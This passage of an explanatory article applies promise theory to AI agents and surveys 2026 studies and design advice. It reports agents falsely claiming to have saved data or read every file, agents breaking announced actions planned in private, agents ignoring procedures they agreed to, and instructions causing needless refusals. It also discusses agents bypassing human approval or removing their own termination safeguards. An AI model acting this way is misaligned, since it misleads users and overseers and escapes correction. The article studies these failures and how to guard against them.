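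The experiment used four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. With no tools and no information about when the agent would run, 45.9 per cent of replies failed, ranging from 35.5 per cent for Qwen to 59.7 per cent for Ministral. The overall failure rate fell to 32.8 per cent with the basic tools, 28.8 per cent with a memory store and 14.8 per cent with a scheduler. With the memory store, replies often included a false claim that something had been saved.

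GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in only 4.4 per cent of its replies without tools. It usually said that it couldn't do what the user wanted, or explained how the user could do it. When it had a scheduler, it called it for only 34.8 per cent of requests, compared with 54.8 per cent for the small models. But it often asked a question first, such as what time the user wanted, and the test ended before the user could answer, so the low figure doesn't show that it would have failed to schedule the reminder.

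The failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower than the 45.9 per cent. Just over half the requests came from templates, which produced failures about twice as often as commands that people had given to voice assistants. The automatic checker, which combined fixed rules with GPT-6.1 Sol as a judge, also flagged some replies that human annotators considered acceptable. After discounting all such cases, Tang and colleagues still put the rate at 31.5 per cent or more. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged its own replies, which is a reason for some caution about its 4.4 per cent rate.

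They then tried three fixes on the small models. The table gives the changes in percentage points. A refusal is needless if the agent had the tools to carry out the request.

| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Needless refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts, such as "You run only when the user sends a message" | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Add instructions to call the right tool or admit that there is none | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
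| Check each reply and have the model rewrite any that fail | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts has almost no downside, but it helps only when the agent can't do the task anyway. The instructions work much better without tools, but when the models had a scheduler, the instructions made them refuse to set reminders they could have set. Rewriting the replies did best on both counts, although it increased needless refusals by 5 points when the agent had a memory store. Rewriting also doesn't change the agent's tool calls, so if the agent failed to schedule a reminder, the user gets an honest reply but still no reminder. The same checker chose the replies to rewrite and scored the results, which may make rewriting look better than it is.

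### Announcements in games

An agent that can keep a promise may still have a reason to break it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with six standard games. In one, the diner's dilemma, five people agree to split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 units of enjoyment and costs 8, and a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each person gains 3. If one person switches to the expensive dish, the bill rises from 10 to 16 and each share rises from 2 to 3.2, so that person gains 6.8 and the others gain 1.8 each. If everyone switches for the same reason, each gains only 2.

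The experimenters gave each model the rules, an announcement it had supposedly made and the announcements of the other players, and asked what it would do. On average, the nine models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. Rates ranged from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 56.6 per cent and GPT-5 at 63.9 per cent.

The experimenters assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. In promise theory, an agent can't promise on another's behalf, so these announcements weren't the models' own promises, and the results don't show that the models break more than half their promises. The experimenters also told the models to maximise their own outcome, and each game lasted one round, so a player who broke its word had no reputation to lose.

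If the experimenters assigned every possible announcement equally often, an agent that ignored its own announcement would contradict it half the time in the three games with two options and five times in six in the three games with six options. The average would be two-thirds, which is not far above the models' rate of 56.6 per cent. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7 per cent in groups of three, four and five. Much of the result could therefore come from models treating the announcement as irrelevant, which was arguably a sensible reading of their instructions.

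Models deviated an average of 72.9 per cent of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4 per cent of the time when their gain would harm it.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, removed two of these limitations. Groups of five agents wrote their own announcements and played ten rounds. In each round an agent made a private plan, announced an action and then acted. Afterwards it scored the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and saw those scores when it made its next plan. The share of announcements that agents broke, when all five used the same model, varied enormously between games:

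| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% (the reward depends on the least effort anyone makes) | 61.9% (one player must bear a cost or all lose) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (the reward depends on the least effort anyone makes) | 96.7% (diner's dilemma) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (a lake collapses if the players overfish it) | 98.6% (a bar is fun only if fewer than half the players go) |

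The agents were therefore unreliable even when they had made the promises themselves and had future consequences to consider. How often each model kept its promises also varied between games, so an estimate of trustworthiness from one game could be badly wrong in another.

A broken promise also isn't always harmful. In the diner's dilemma, the Llama agents broke 98.4 per cent of their announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. Their average payoff was 2.99, close to the maximum for the whole group. The GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often, but they ordered the expensive dish and got 2.00.

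An agent can also keep its promises without being generous. When Shi and colleagues mixed Claude and GPT-5.2 agents, both usually began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they announced and ordered the expensive one. Their trust scores, which measured how well an announcement predicted an action, rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0, while their payoffs stayed at 2.00. Promise theory defines trustworthiness in the same way.

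Agents sometimes broke fewer announcements when they played repeated rounds. In the diner's dilemma, groups of Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and 6 per cent in the second, though the rate then settled between 12 and 28 per cent. But in the game that needs a volunteer, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10 per cent to more than 30 per cent.

In mixed groups, one agent could also do much worse than the rest. A single Llama agent dining with four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 when it announced first, while they averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Llama acted as if the others' announcements were commitments, while the others acted as if announcements were only talk. This is the problem of shared vocabulary again, because all five agents used the same words but didn't agree on what an announcement meant. The gap between their averages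 remained after ten rounds, although it was much smaller in the other games.

In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90 per cent of the deviations already appeared in the agent's private plan. This may be calculated deceit, but the experimenters had asked for the planned action and the planned announcement separately, which suggests that the two might differ, and had again told the agents to maximise their own outcome. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

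Reputation may matter even less outside the laboratory. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to protect. It introduces a benchmark in which agents negotiate contracts with each other instead of relying on promises alone.

### Promises about work

In ordinary work, an agent usually has no opponent to exploit, and it makes its promises in its own words, but it can still break them. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who tells an agent to open fifty files one at a time. The agent agrees, then processes all fifty with a single command.

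Shin tested six models that are now old: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two open models, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B. In 60 sessions with the plainest wording, no model followed the procedure, although they said they would in at least 90 per cent of cases. When the user forbade batch reading, Claude Sonnet 4 complied every time, but GPT-4o still never did. Removing the batch tools raised compliance from zero to 74.7 per cent. A single correction partway through fixed all 30 sessions in which Shin tried it.

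Whether models kept their promises also depended on the task. They recorded a reason for each decision in 97 per cent of sessions when asked to, but hid personal data before analysing a file in only 4 per cent, even though they had no batch tool to use as a shortcut. Shin plausibly attributes this to training that rewards helpful-looking text and may take no account of the steps behind it. Shin also claims to prove that such training makes broken promises inevitable, but shows only that a better-behaved model could earn the same reward. That doesn't establish which of the two models training will produce.

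Newer models have a related fault. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve of them to review collections of files, for example to check a billing service for security problems. The models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Grok-4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models. Every collection was small enough for the model to take in at once. The test was lenient, since a file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line unique to it.

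Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. The agent claimed that the review was complete in 52.8 per cent of these incomplete reviews, did not mention the gap in 27.5 per cent and admitted it in 19.6 per cent. Counting both false claims and omissions, slightly more than half of all reviews misled the user about how much the agent had read.

In promise theory, "I read every file" is a promise about the past, like the neighbour's "I fed your cat", so a false claim to have done so is a deceptive or mistaken promise. An agent that says nothing about a file hasn't promised to have read it. But users had asked the agents to explain how they scoped the review, so they could reasonably have expected to hear about unread files.

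Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47 per cent of its runs, more often than any other model. Among incomplete reviews, Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports, at 59.0 per cent, and GPT-5.6-luna had the highest, at 96.2 per cent. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of these defects, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file.

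In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or forbade the agent to delegate parts of the work to other agents. Delegation led to more complete reviews, but when a delegated review was incomplete, the final report was misleading in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. As with the shop and its couriers, an agent that collects other agents' reports can pass on a promise that no agent kept.

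The researchers made the reviews demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the fault, so these rates don't apply to all work. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison against it.

Both experiments depended on logs of what the agents did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) explains that a log is better evidence than a report because the surrounding software records each tool call as it happens, while the agent writes its own plan and final message. When nine people read only the text of sessions in Shin's experiment, their majority verdict didn't identify any of the 15 sessions in which the agent had kept its promise.

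### Promises that fall due later

An agent can also break a promise by forgetting it. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether agents remember to do postponed tasks at the right time while carrying on with another activity over a simulated week. Agents are scored with F1, which falls when they miss a task or act at the wrong time. The highest score among the eight models tested was 65.1 per cent, from an agent based on GPT-5.4.

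An agent that remembers its promise must also work out whether a later cancellation releases it. Wei and colleagues studied this in 1,440 scripted episodes. In a typical one, Alice asks a team's assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Someone later tells it not to bother. Under the rule for social commitments, Alice can release the assistant from its promise, as can anyone she has named or the operator's policy authorises. A colleague or manager can't do so on rank alone.

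Small and large models tended to make opposite mistakes. After Alice herself had cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the task in 69 per cent of runs, often after acknowledging the cancellation. Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the task in 89 per cent of runs when a colleague with no authority told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83 per cent. Some models also dropped promises that nobody had cancelled; Llama-3.1-8B did so in 64 per cent of runs.

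Wei and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a paragraph stating who may cancel a request. It largely stopped the larger models from obeying the wrong people, and GPT-6.1 Sol's share of fully correct episodes rose from 50 to 81 per cent, but the smaller models still acted on cancelled promises. The second was a ledger in which the agent recorded each promise and any change to it. It cut the share of Qwen3.5-9B's runs that carried out a cancelled promise from 67 to 6 per cent.

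Without the paragraph, the agents wrote unauthorised cancellations into the ledger and then obeyed them. The two remedies worked best together. GPT-6-luna got 49 per cent of episodes right with the paragraph alone and 83 per cent with both.

The experimenters wrote the assistant's promise in these episodes, so the results show how agents manage an existing promise, not how carefully they make one. The standard of correctness also comes from outside promise theory. In the theory, an agent can withdraw its own promise for any reason, including a colleague's remark. Alice's cancellation withdraws her acceptance, so booking the room anyway would be an imposition on her. The theory can describe both booking the room after Alice cancels and dropping the task because a colleague said so, but the second is wrong only under a rule about release, which the theory doesn't supply.

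### Agreement on a single answer

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of language-model agents could agree on a number. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on any one of the starting numbers. This was an easier task than that of the bank's machines, which had to agree on which withdrawal came first. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, each agent proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop or after 50 rounds.

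Of 600 runs in which every agent was trying to cooperate, only 41.6 per cent ended in valid agreement. Of the two models, Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. The success rate fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with sixteen. Mentioning that some agents might be malicious, when none were, lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

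Most failures were stalls, in which the agents ran out of rounds without agreeing. Agreement became even rarer when Berdoz and colleagues added agents instructed to disrupt the group, but most failures were still stalls, and the group seldom stopped on an invalid result. For a bank, a stall is better than an invalid result because a delayed payment is easier to correct than two conflicting ones.

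The task would be trivial for ordinary software. If no machine failed and every message arrived, each machine could send its number to the others and adopt the smallest, and they would all agree after one exchange. The agents had no such rule. The experimenters advised them to look at what most of the others were proposing, but the agents' random starting numbers were usually all different, leaving no majority to join at first. The experiment therefore tests whether models can improvise an agreement, and gives little evidence about whether they could follow Paxos or Raft step by step.

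*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (November 2026) reports more favourable results. It tested seven small open models on dividing up goals. Agents had to resolve conflicting choices without discussion. Five of the models agreed at the first attempt in more than 90 per cent of conflicts, and Gemma 4 12B did so in 99.0 per cent. The other two, both Llama models, did so in 70.7 and 60.6 per cent.

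This is consistent with the earlier result, because most of the conflicts involved only two agents, which have far fewer ways to disagree than sixteen agents choosing among 51 numbers. The software also settled any remaining conflict at random. Agreement didn't ensure a good plan, since both Llama models did worse overall than a simple method that used no language model.

### Adding classical algorithms

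If models are poor at improvising agreement, ordinary software might help them reach it. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested a filter originally designed for conventional machines. Before an agent sees the other agents' proposed numbers, the filter removes a fixed count of the highest and the same count of the lowest. The agent then bases its own proposal on the rest.

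The experiment used 15 cooperative agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and added increasing numbers of saboteurs. With two saboteurs, the group was well within the classical limit for Byzantine faults, so a suitable algorithm could have reached agreement. Without the filter, the agents agreed in 0 to 80 per cent of trials, across batches of ten with different settings. With the filter, they agreed in every trial with two saboteurs and in at least 90 per cent of trials with four.

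In one batch, the software filter raised agreement from 60 to 100 per cent even though there were no saboteurs. It discarded the six highest and six lowest of the 15 proposals. The remaining three were usually close together, so the filter had already removed most of the disagreement. Since all the agents received the same proposals, a program that took the middle one would have produced agreement immediately without any language model.

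The saboteurs were also easy to defeat, because they pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes numbers. Nobody had told them about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer saboteur could propose numbers inside the cooperative agents' range. The filter made little difference in a network where not every agent could hear every other, because the agents already agreed most of the time. Anand and Pappas counted any shared number as a success, even one that no agent had started with, so their success rates aren't comparable with those of Berdoz and colleagues.

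Written answers are harder to filter than numbers because they have no highest or lowest value. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts filtering to questions with checkable answers. Each agent assesses how much confidence the others' answers deserve instead of relying on the senders' promises, because a dishonest agent could exaggerate its confidence.

### Imitating a protocol and running one

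These agreement experiments tested only open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, none of them frontier models, so the 41.6 per cent may not hold for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5 or their successors. The gap between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B suggests that stronger models would do better, but two sizes from one family aren't enough to estimate by how much.

Carrying out a protocol such as Paxos in conversation would be difficult even for a stronger model, because an acceptor has to report its earlier answers accurately and keep to them every time. An acceptor that did so 99 times in 100 could still let a group choose two values. In the experiments on work and cancelled requests, models failed at similar tasks, such as reporting what they had done and keeping track of whether a promise still applied.

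Instead of acting as an acceptor itself, the agent can send its proposal to ordinary consensus software through a tool call and read back the decision. The software runs the protocol, so the protocol's guarantees don't depend on the model's memory. A model can also write such software. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes a search in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used GPT-6.1 Sol to devise consensus protocols over 20 rounds, with measurements of how long each protocol took to reach decisions. Engineers can test such a program, or prove it correct, before anyone relies on it, which they can't do for a conversation that hasn't happened yet.

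The low success rates in conversation therefore don't apply to agents that call consensus software. Such agents could still fail by submitting the wrong proposal, saying they had submitted one when they hadn't, or reading the decision and then doing something else. In the bank example, all five machines could correctly record that the £80 withdrawal came first while an agent told the customer that the £50 withdrawal had gone through.

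## Designing cooperation among many software agents

Consensus software settles only the questions that agents send to it, so anyone designing a group of agents has to decide which questions to send and what the agents will promise each other about everything else. For example, coding agents may share a repository, which stores a program's files and their history. Each agent works on its own copy and then merges its changes into the main version, where they can damage someone else's work.

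Suppose the online bookshop, its courier and a payments company jointly maintain a checkout program, and each has its own coding agent. The shop's agent writes the checkout page, the courier's agent writes the part that quotes delivery prices, and the payments agent writes the part that charges cards. No company can give orders to another's agent. The three companies have appointed a human maintainer for the repository.

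### What happens without a plan

In *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes running several copies of the coding agent Claude Code on one app. Two agents each wrote a file changing the database's structure and numbered it 267, so the second file overwrote the first without warning. Another agent mistook a different agent's deliberate change for a bug and undid it. Agents also worked from outdated information, for example by starting on a bug that another had fixed ten minutes earlier.

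Meiklejohn had spent a decade studying how separate machines coordinate and recognised these as old database problems with known solutions. He isn't sure how well the solutions will transfer to agents, which, unlike copies of a database, can hallucinate or lose track of what they were doing.

*Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, argues that better models won't solve the problem of coordinating agents, although some researchers expect them to. A request for "an app to track recipes" fits many different programs, and the agents have to write parts of the same one. They therefore face a consensus problem, and the 1985 proof that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision applies however capable they are.

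The post also compares an agent that misreads the request to a machine with a Byzantine fault. If that comparison holds, three coding agents couldn't tolerate even one misreading, since tolerating one takes four participants. This seems too pessimistic, because the limit applies to participants that can rely only on each other's messages, and coding agents can also run tests. As the post points out, a failed test can stop an agent that would otherwise have continued with the wrong idea. Better models may also misread requests less often, but they can't stop two agents from choosing 267 at the same moment, because neither can see what the other hasn't yet shared.

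### What each agent promises

The design uses two ordinary programs as well as the coding agents. A *merge queue* takes finished changes one at a time, and a test program checks them. The main promises are these:

| Subject | Offer | Acceptance | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Each agent will change only its own folder | The queue will take changes to a folder only from that folder's agent | The queue, at every merge | The queue refuses the change |
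| Tests | The courier's agent will supply code that passes the shop's tests | The shop's agent will use code that passes them | The test program | The maintainer restores the last working version |
| Deadline | The courier will have delivery quotes ready by Thursday, if the shop settles the address format by Tuesday | The shop will use the quotes from Friday | The shop, on Thursday evening | The shop launches with a flat delivery price |
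| Notices | Each agent will announce changes to functions that others use, with its reasons | The other agents will read the notices before starting work | The test program, when it combines changes | The queue holds the change until the agents fix it |

The condition on files is part of what the queue accepts, for the same reason that the bank put its conditions on the account. The queue still applies this condition when a careless agent forgets its promise to stay in its folder.

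The shop writes the tests for delivery quotes because it will have to use the quotes. If the courier's agent wrote both the code and the tests, it could pass by weakening the tests. The courier company, rather than its agent, makes the promise about Thursday because the agent may not be running then. The flat price is the shop's own fallback, so it works even if nobody at the courier answers the phone.

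### The few decisions that need an arbiter

The agents can do most of this work without making a joint decision, and they can write in their own folders in any order. But they must agree on a single order for merges and on who has taken each task.

Suppose the main version is number 40, and the courier agent and the payments agent both start from it. Each adds a database change numbered 267. The queue merges the courier agent's change, which produces version 41. It then refuses the payments agent's change because it started from version 40. The payments agent fetches version 41, finds that the number 267 is in use, renumbers its own change 268 and submits it again.

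The queue must also test changes in combination. If the courier's agent renames the function that returns a price while the shop's agent adds a call to it under the old name, each change passes its tests alone. The changes are in different files, so neither overwrites the other, but together they break the program.

Testing limits how fast the queue can merge changes. If ten changes arrive together and the tests take ten minutes, the queue needs 100 minutes to merge them one by one. Letting the agents test and merge without a queue would take just as long and use far more computing. All ten would test their changes, one would merge, and the other nine would have to update and test again, for a total of 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 test runs instead of 10.

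To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! objects that work is still lost when a single supervisor merges changes. This is true, because an agent may have to discard a half-finished page when someone else's design is merged first. The merge queue makes the loss visible but doesn't prevent it. The companies can reduce the loss by merging the format of a delivery quote before any agent writes code that depends on it.

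To divide up tasks, the agents need a service that checks whether a task is free and records the claim in one step. With only a shared list, two agents can both read that bug 12 is free before either writes its name beside it. The service would give the bug to one agent and refuse the other. Claims should also expire, since an agent may crash while holding one.

An agent whose claim has expired may still finish the job late, after another agent has taken over. The queue will refuse the late change if the other agent's change has already been accepted. Claims don't have to be perfect, because they are there to save effort and the queue protects the files. *pact*, a tool for coding agents that share a repository, also separates claims from file protection. Its claims are advisory, because a compulsory lock could leave every agent stuck if the holder crashed.

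*pact* works only for agents that share a file system. According to its documentation, coordinating separate machines would require consensus. The three companies need a service they can all reach. A single server is enough if they can wait an hour for someone to repair it if it fails. Otherwise, they can use Raft to run the queue and the claims on five machines.

Leaving out any part of the design produces a recognisable failure:

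| Missing part | Failure |
|---|---|
| Version check in the queue | One agent's file silently replaces another's |
| Tests of combined changes | Two changes that work separately break the program |
| Claims on tasks | Two agents fix the same bug |
| Notices | An agent relies on a function that no longer exists |
| Reasons for changes | An agent undoes a deliberate change as if it were a mistake |

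Notices are the hardest part to get right, because they depend on agents remembering to send them. In one run with *pact*, agents sent 85 messages, of which 41 were routine status reports, and an urgent one went unread for 38 minutes. After the developers told agents to write only when they needed something back, 28 agents sent four messages in three runs. Without one of those four, a crash would have reached the finished program. In another run, agents sent 51 of 59 messages to agents that had already shut down, so those messages were never read.

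*pact* now automatically notifies a file's subscribers when an agent releases its claim on that file. In the tool's own trials, agents released their claims 31 times out of 31 but hardly sent any messages. These numbers are small, but the change is sensible because an ordinary program now keeps a promise that previously relied on a model to send a message.

### Testing Burgess's checklist

Burgess ends his April 2026 paper with seven design steps, which he calls a cooperative manifesto. Applied to the repository, they look like this:

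| Burgess's step | In the repository |
|---|---|
| Define and promise the intended outcome in detail and in advance | A customer can see a delivery price, pay and get a receipt, with tests for each |
| Identify the agents' languages and a common one | A file that defines shared terms, such as the unit for prices |
| Identify what agents can do and what they will accept | The table of offers and acceptances |
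| Constrain the agents to safe and desired states | Folder permissions and the merge queue |
| Set a schedule for checking | Tests at every merge, and a human reading of some changes |
| Watch how agents make their assessments | Tests that the agent under test cannot edit |
| Provide alternatives in case of a broken promise | The flat delivery price and the last working version |

The checklist is useful, since a designer who followed it would probably think of the fallback price and of protecting the tests. But none of the steps involves identifying which decisions the agents have to make together, so a designer could complete all seven and still have two database changes numbered 267. The step on safe states comes closest, but it doesn't include looking for decisions that need a single order.

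Two of the steps also need care. Defining the outcome in full detail would amount to writing the program, so the companies should save the detail for the places where their parts meet. Providing alternatives can conflict with claims, which exist to prevent duplicated work. The shop would cause such duplication if it asked two agents to write the same code in case one failed. A standby agent that takes over when a claim expires gives much of the same protection for less work.

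Burgess adds that blaming the provider of a broken promise is useless. Blame won't fix the checkout page, but the companies still need to know whose change broke it so they can check that agent more closely. He reports no trial of the checklist, so the case for it rests on his experience and examples like this one.

### Prompts as loose limits

The companies direct their agents with prompts. Burgess grants that prompts are commands on some level, but compares a prompt to "a vague bounding constraint". In his notation, a prompt is an acceptance promise, by which the user agrees to take part of what the agent already offers.

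Suppose the courier's agent can write thousands of programs. The prompt "Add delivery quotes" rules out most of them, but leaves open whether prices include tax, whether they are in pounds or pence, and what to show for an unknown address. If each of these three choices has two options, eight programs remain. A longer prompt might settle two of the choices, leaving two programs.

On this reading, a prompt can narrow what an agent offers but can't extend it. Adding "make no mistakes" doesn't enable an agent to avoid mistakes it can't detect. But a prompt often also supplies facts the agent needs for the job, such as the courier's price list. It seems better to treat those facts as an offer from the user, and the rest of the prompt as a request that the agent's owner has set the agent up to accept.

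Even two agents on the same model may settle the open choices differently, because each works from its own context. The courier's agent has been reading files in which "price" means pence, and the shop's agent files in which it means pounds. The courier's agent returns a price of 450, meaning £4.50, and the checkout page charges the customer £450. Naming the value "price_in_pence" or testing with a known delivery price would prevent this.

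People misread agents' words in the same way. *pact* used to show how many seconds a claim had left, so an 80-second-old claim appeared as "3520s". An operator thought the agent had held the file for almost an hour and cancelled the claim while the agent was still working.

Agents that share a model are also less useful as checks on each other. Suppose one change in five has a security fault and a reviewing agent catches 70 per cent of these faults, leaving them in 6 per cent of changes. A second, equally accurate reviewer that made its mistakes independently would reduce this to 1.8 per cent, but one that missed the same faults would leave it at 6 per cent.

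jedi.be's *Trust, Accountability and AI Coding Swarms*, a practitioner's post that applies promise theory to coding agents, goes further and calls AI checks on AI an infinite regress. That overstates the problem, since an imperfect check can still catch faults. But the post sensibly recommends adding checks of a different kind, such as programs that search code for known weaknesses or feed it random input.

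### Promises and commands in current systems

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for delegating work to an agent whose tools, memory and plans the client can't see. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that version 1.0 became final in March 2026 and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, in August.

Each A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, which lists its skills and how to reach it. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference guide to the standard's messages, describes a skill as something the agent is "likely to succeed at". This is close to an offer promise, because it states what the agent can do without guaranteeing it. The card also lists technical capabilities, such as sending updates to a client, which Ghumare calls "a promise, not a wish list". An agent whose card doesn't list these updates must answer requests for them with an error.

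The client can state which formats it will accept, and it chooses a connection method from the agent's list. If it can't use any of the listed methods, the work never starts.

A request to do a task is an imposition, since the agent hasn't yet agreed to it. The agent can mark the task "rejected", at once or later if it can't or won't continue. The courier's agent could therefore turn down a job from the shop without breaking the standard. But a task has no dedicated field for a deadline. The shop would have to write "by Thursday" in its message or in a general field for extra data, and the courier's agent might not treat it as part of the promise.

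The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers how agents use tools, such as a search engine or the merge queue. A tool's description states what it offers, but a call to the tool is a command. Burgess models these calls as impositions that the tool has promised to accept, subject to its access controls.

MCP does not supply the claims service. Since a major revision in July 2026, the protocol itself no longer keeps a session between calls (Kearns, 2026, *MCP in production*), so a claim on bug 12 has to be stored in a database that every call can reach. The announcement of the revision also describes interactive screens that a tool can supply (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The tool declares the screens' templates in advance for security review, and any action a user takes on a screen goes through the same consent checks as a direct call.

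Many companies use an *orchestrator*, a central agent that assigns work to others. Microsoft (2025) describes a banking design in which the orchestrator sends transfers to a payments agent and investment questions to an adviser agent. These assignments are commands, which suit a bank that owns all the agents. The bookshop's orchestrator could command the shop's own agents in this way, but it could only make requests of the courier's agents.

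The *pact* software lets an orchestrator connect through MCP to see who has claimed which file, but doesn't let it make a claim for another agent. The documentation describes a claim as a promise by the agent doing the work. This matches promise theory's main rule, that agents promise only their own behaviour, although the documentation doesn't mention the theory.

Liu proposed in September 2026 to base commitments on people instead of agents. Agents come and go, so each person would have a permanent ledger that any of their agents could read and add to. The rules for signing depend on what is at stake:

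- One side alone signs routine updates, such as a new version number.
- Both sides sign any change to a commitment, such as moving the deadline from Thursday to Friday.
- If they disagree, or one side doesn't reply in time, the question goes to the two people.

Before countersigning, the shop's agent would record its own view of the delay and then read the courier's reasons. Liu tested the idea behind this in 1,908 trials with one model. With limited means of checking, the model adopted a wrong answer in 54.2 per cent of cases when it was shown that answer first, and in 31.6 per cent when it had already recorded its own. With full means of checking, it adopted a wrong answer shown first in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Liu treats the results as exploratory because a planned check on the experiment failed. They suggest that a reviewer's means of checking matter even more than the order in which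 it reads.

Liu also limits what an agent can agree to:

authority = min(memory scope, trust, human approval)

An agent that can read the whole ledger and has an excellent record still can't move the deadline if its owner hasn't approved such changes. But taking the minimum of access, record and approval makes sense only if all three are on the same scale, which Liu leaves as an open problem. Liu has a working system for one person's agents, but the exchange between different people's ledgers is still a design.

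| Arrangement | Promises | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | Agent Cards, and the formats a client accepts | Requests to start or cancel a task |
| MCP | Descriptions of tools | Calls to tools |
| Orchestrator | Specialists' stated functions | Assignments of work |
| Liu's ledgers | Commitments between people | A person's standing instructions to their own agents |

At least one company says it uses promise theory directly. In *How To Understand & Optimize Agentic AI Workforces with Promise Theory*, a Modern CTO Podcast episode sponsored by A&I Solutions, the company's Tony Davis says that it governs more than a thousand agents this way and that they began to behave differently within a day. He doesn't compare them with agents governed by other means. His system also includes a separate "critic" that grades every customer interaction and leads to punishment for broken promises. Any improvement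 might come from the grading, which a company could adopt without the theory.

### Who can stop an agent

An agent that is free to decline a task may also decline a correction. Suppose the payments agent starts saving customers' card numbers in a file, and the maintainer tells it to stop. In promise theory that instruction is an imposition, so it works only if the agent has promised to accept such instructions and keeps that promise. A cancellation request sent through A2A has the same weakness, because the payments company runs the program that receives it.

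The maintainer does better to control the repository. "The queue will take no more changes from this agent" is a promise about the maintainer's own behaviour, so it needs no cooperation from the agent. The Downstream Principle is most useful here, because the repository is downstream of every agent that writes to it. But closing the queue doesn't stop the agent from sending card numbers somewhere else. The database that holds the numbers needs its own access controls, and only the payments company can switch off the machine the agent runs on.

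Burgess also foresees that an agent waiting for human approval may conclude that the person has broken a promise to reply, and carry on without them. It might rely on the person's past answers instead, because they are quicker to get. If approval is only an instruction in the payments agent's prompt, the agent could decide that last week's approval is enough. But if the queue requires the maintainer's signature on each change, the agent can get on with other work but can't merge anything unsigned.

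Burgess recommends four safeguards, and each has an equivalent in the repository:

- **Tight constraints.** Each agent can write only to its own folder, and can't read card numbers at all.
- **Convergent end states.** A program keeps restoring the approved permissions and settings.
- **Rate limits.** If the maintainer can read 20 changes a day and the three agents produce 60, then 40 will wait or go in unread. A limit of six per agent keeps the total at 18.
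- **Programmed termination.** Burgess borrows this from cells that are programmed to die. An agent's key to the repository could expire after eight hours unless its owner renews it.

He calls convergent end states the only plausible safeguard for safety-critical goals. But repairing a system can't undo the copying of data, as with the salary file, so never giving the agent access to card numbers protects the customers better.

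Burgess wants termination built into the "DNA" of agent systems. If that means the agent's own code, a coding agent with permission to edit that code could remove it, even by accident. An expiring key is safer because the repository checks it, whatever the agent does. On the podcast, Burgess doubted that fences would always hold, and said that agents would need to align their intentions. Alignment may help, but agents can also agree on something that none of their owners wants. A fence doesn't depend on their agreement, although it blocks only the routes it covers.

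jedi.be makes another case for outside limits. The likelihood of a serious failure is unknowable, according to the post, so designers should limit the harm it could do. "Unknowable" is too strong, but a good record does give less reassurance than it seems to. After 1,000 merges without a leak, the rule of succession still puts the chance of a leak at the next merge at 1 in 1,002. At 60 merges a day, that would mean a leak about every 17 days. The true rate may be far lower, but the record can't show it yet. The companies could therefore let agents change the page's colours freely but require a person's signature for anything that touches payments.

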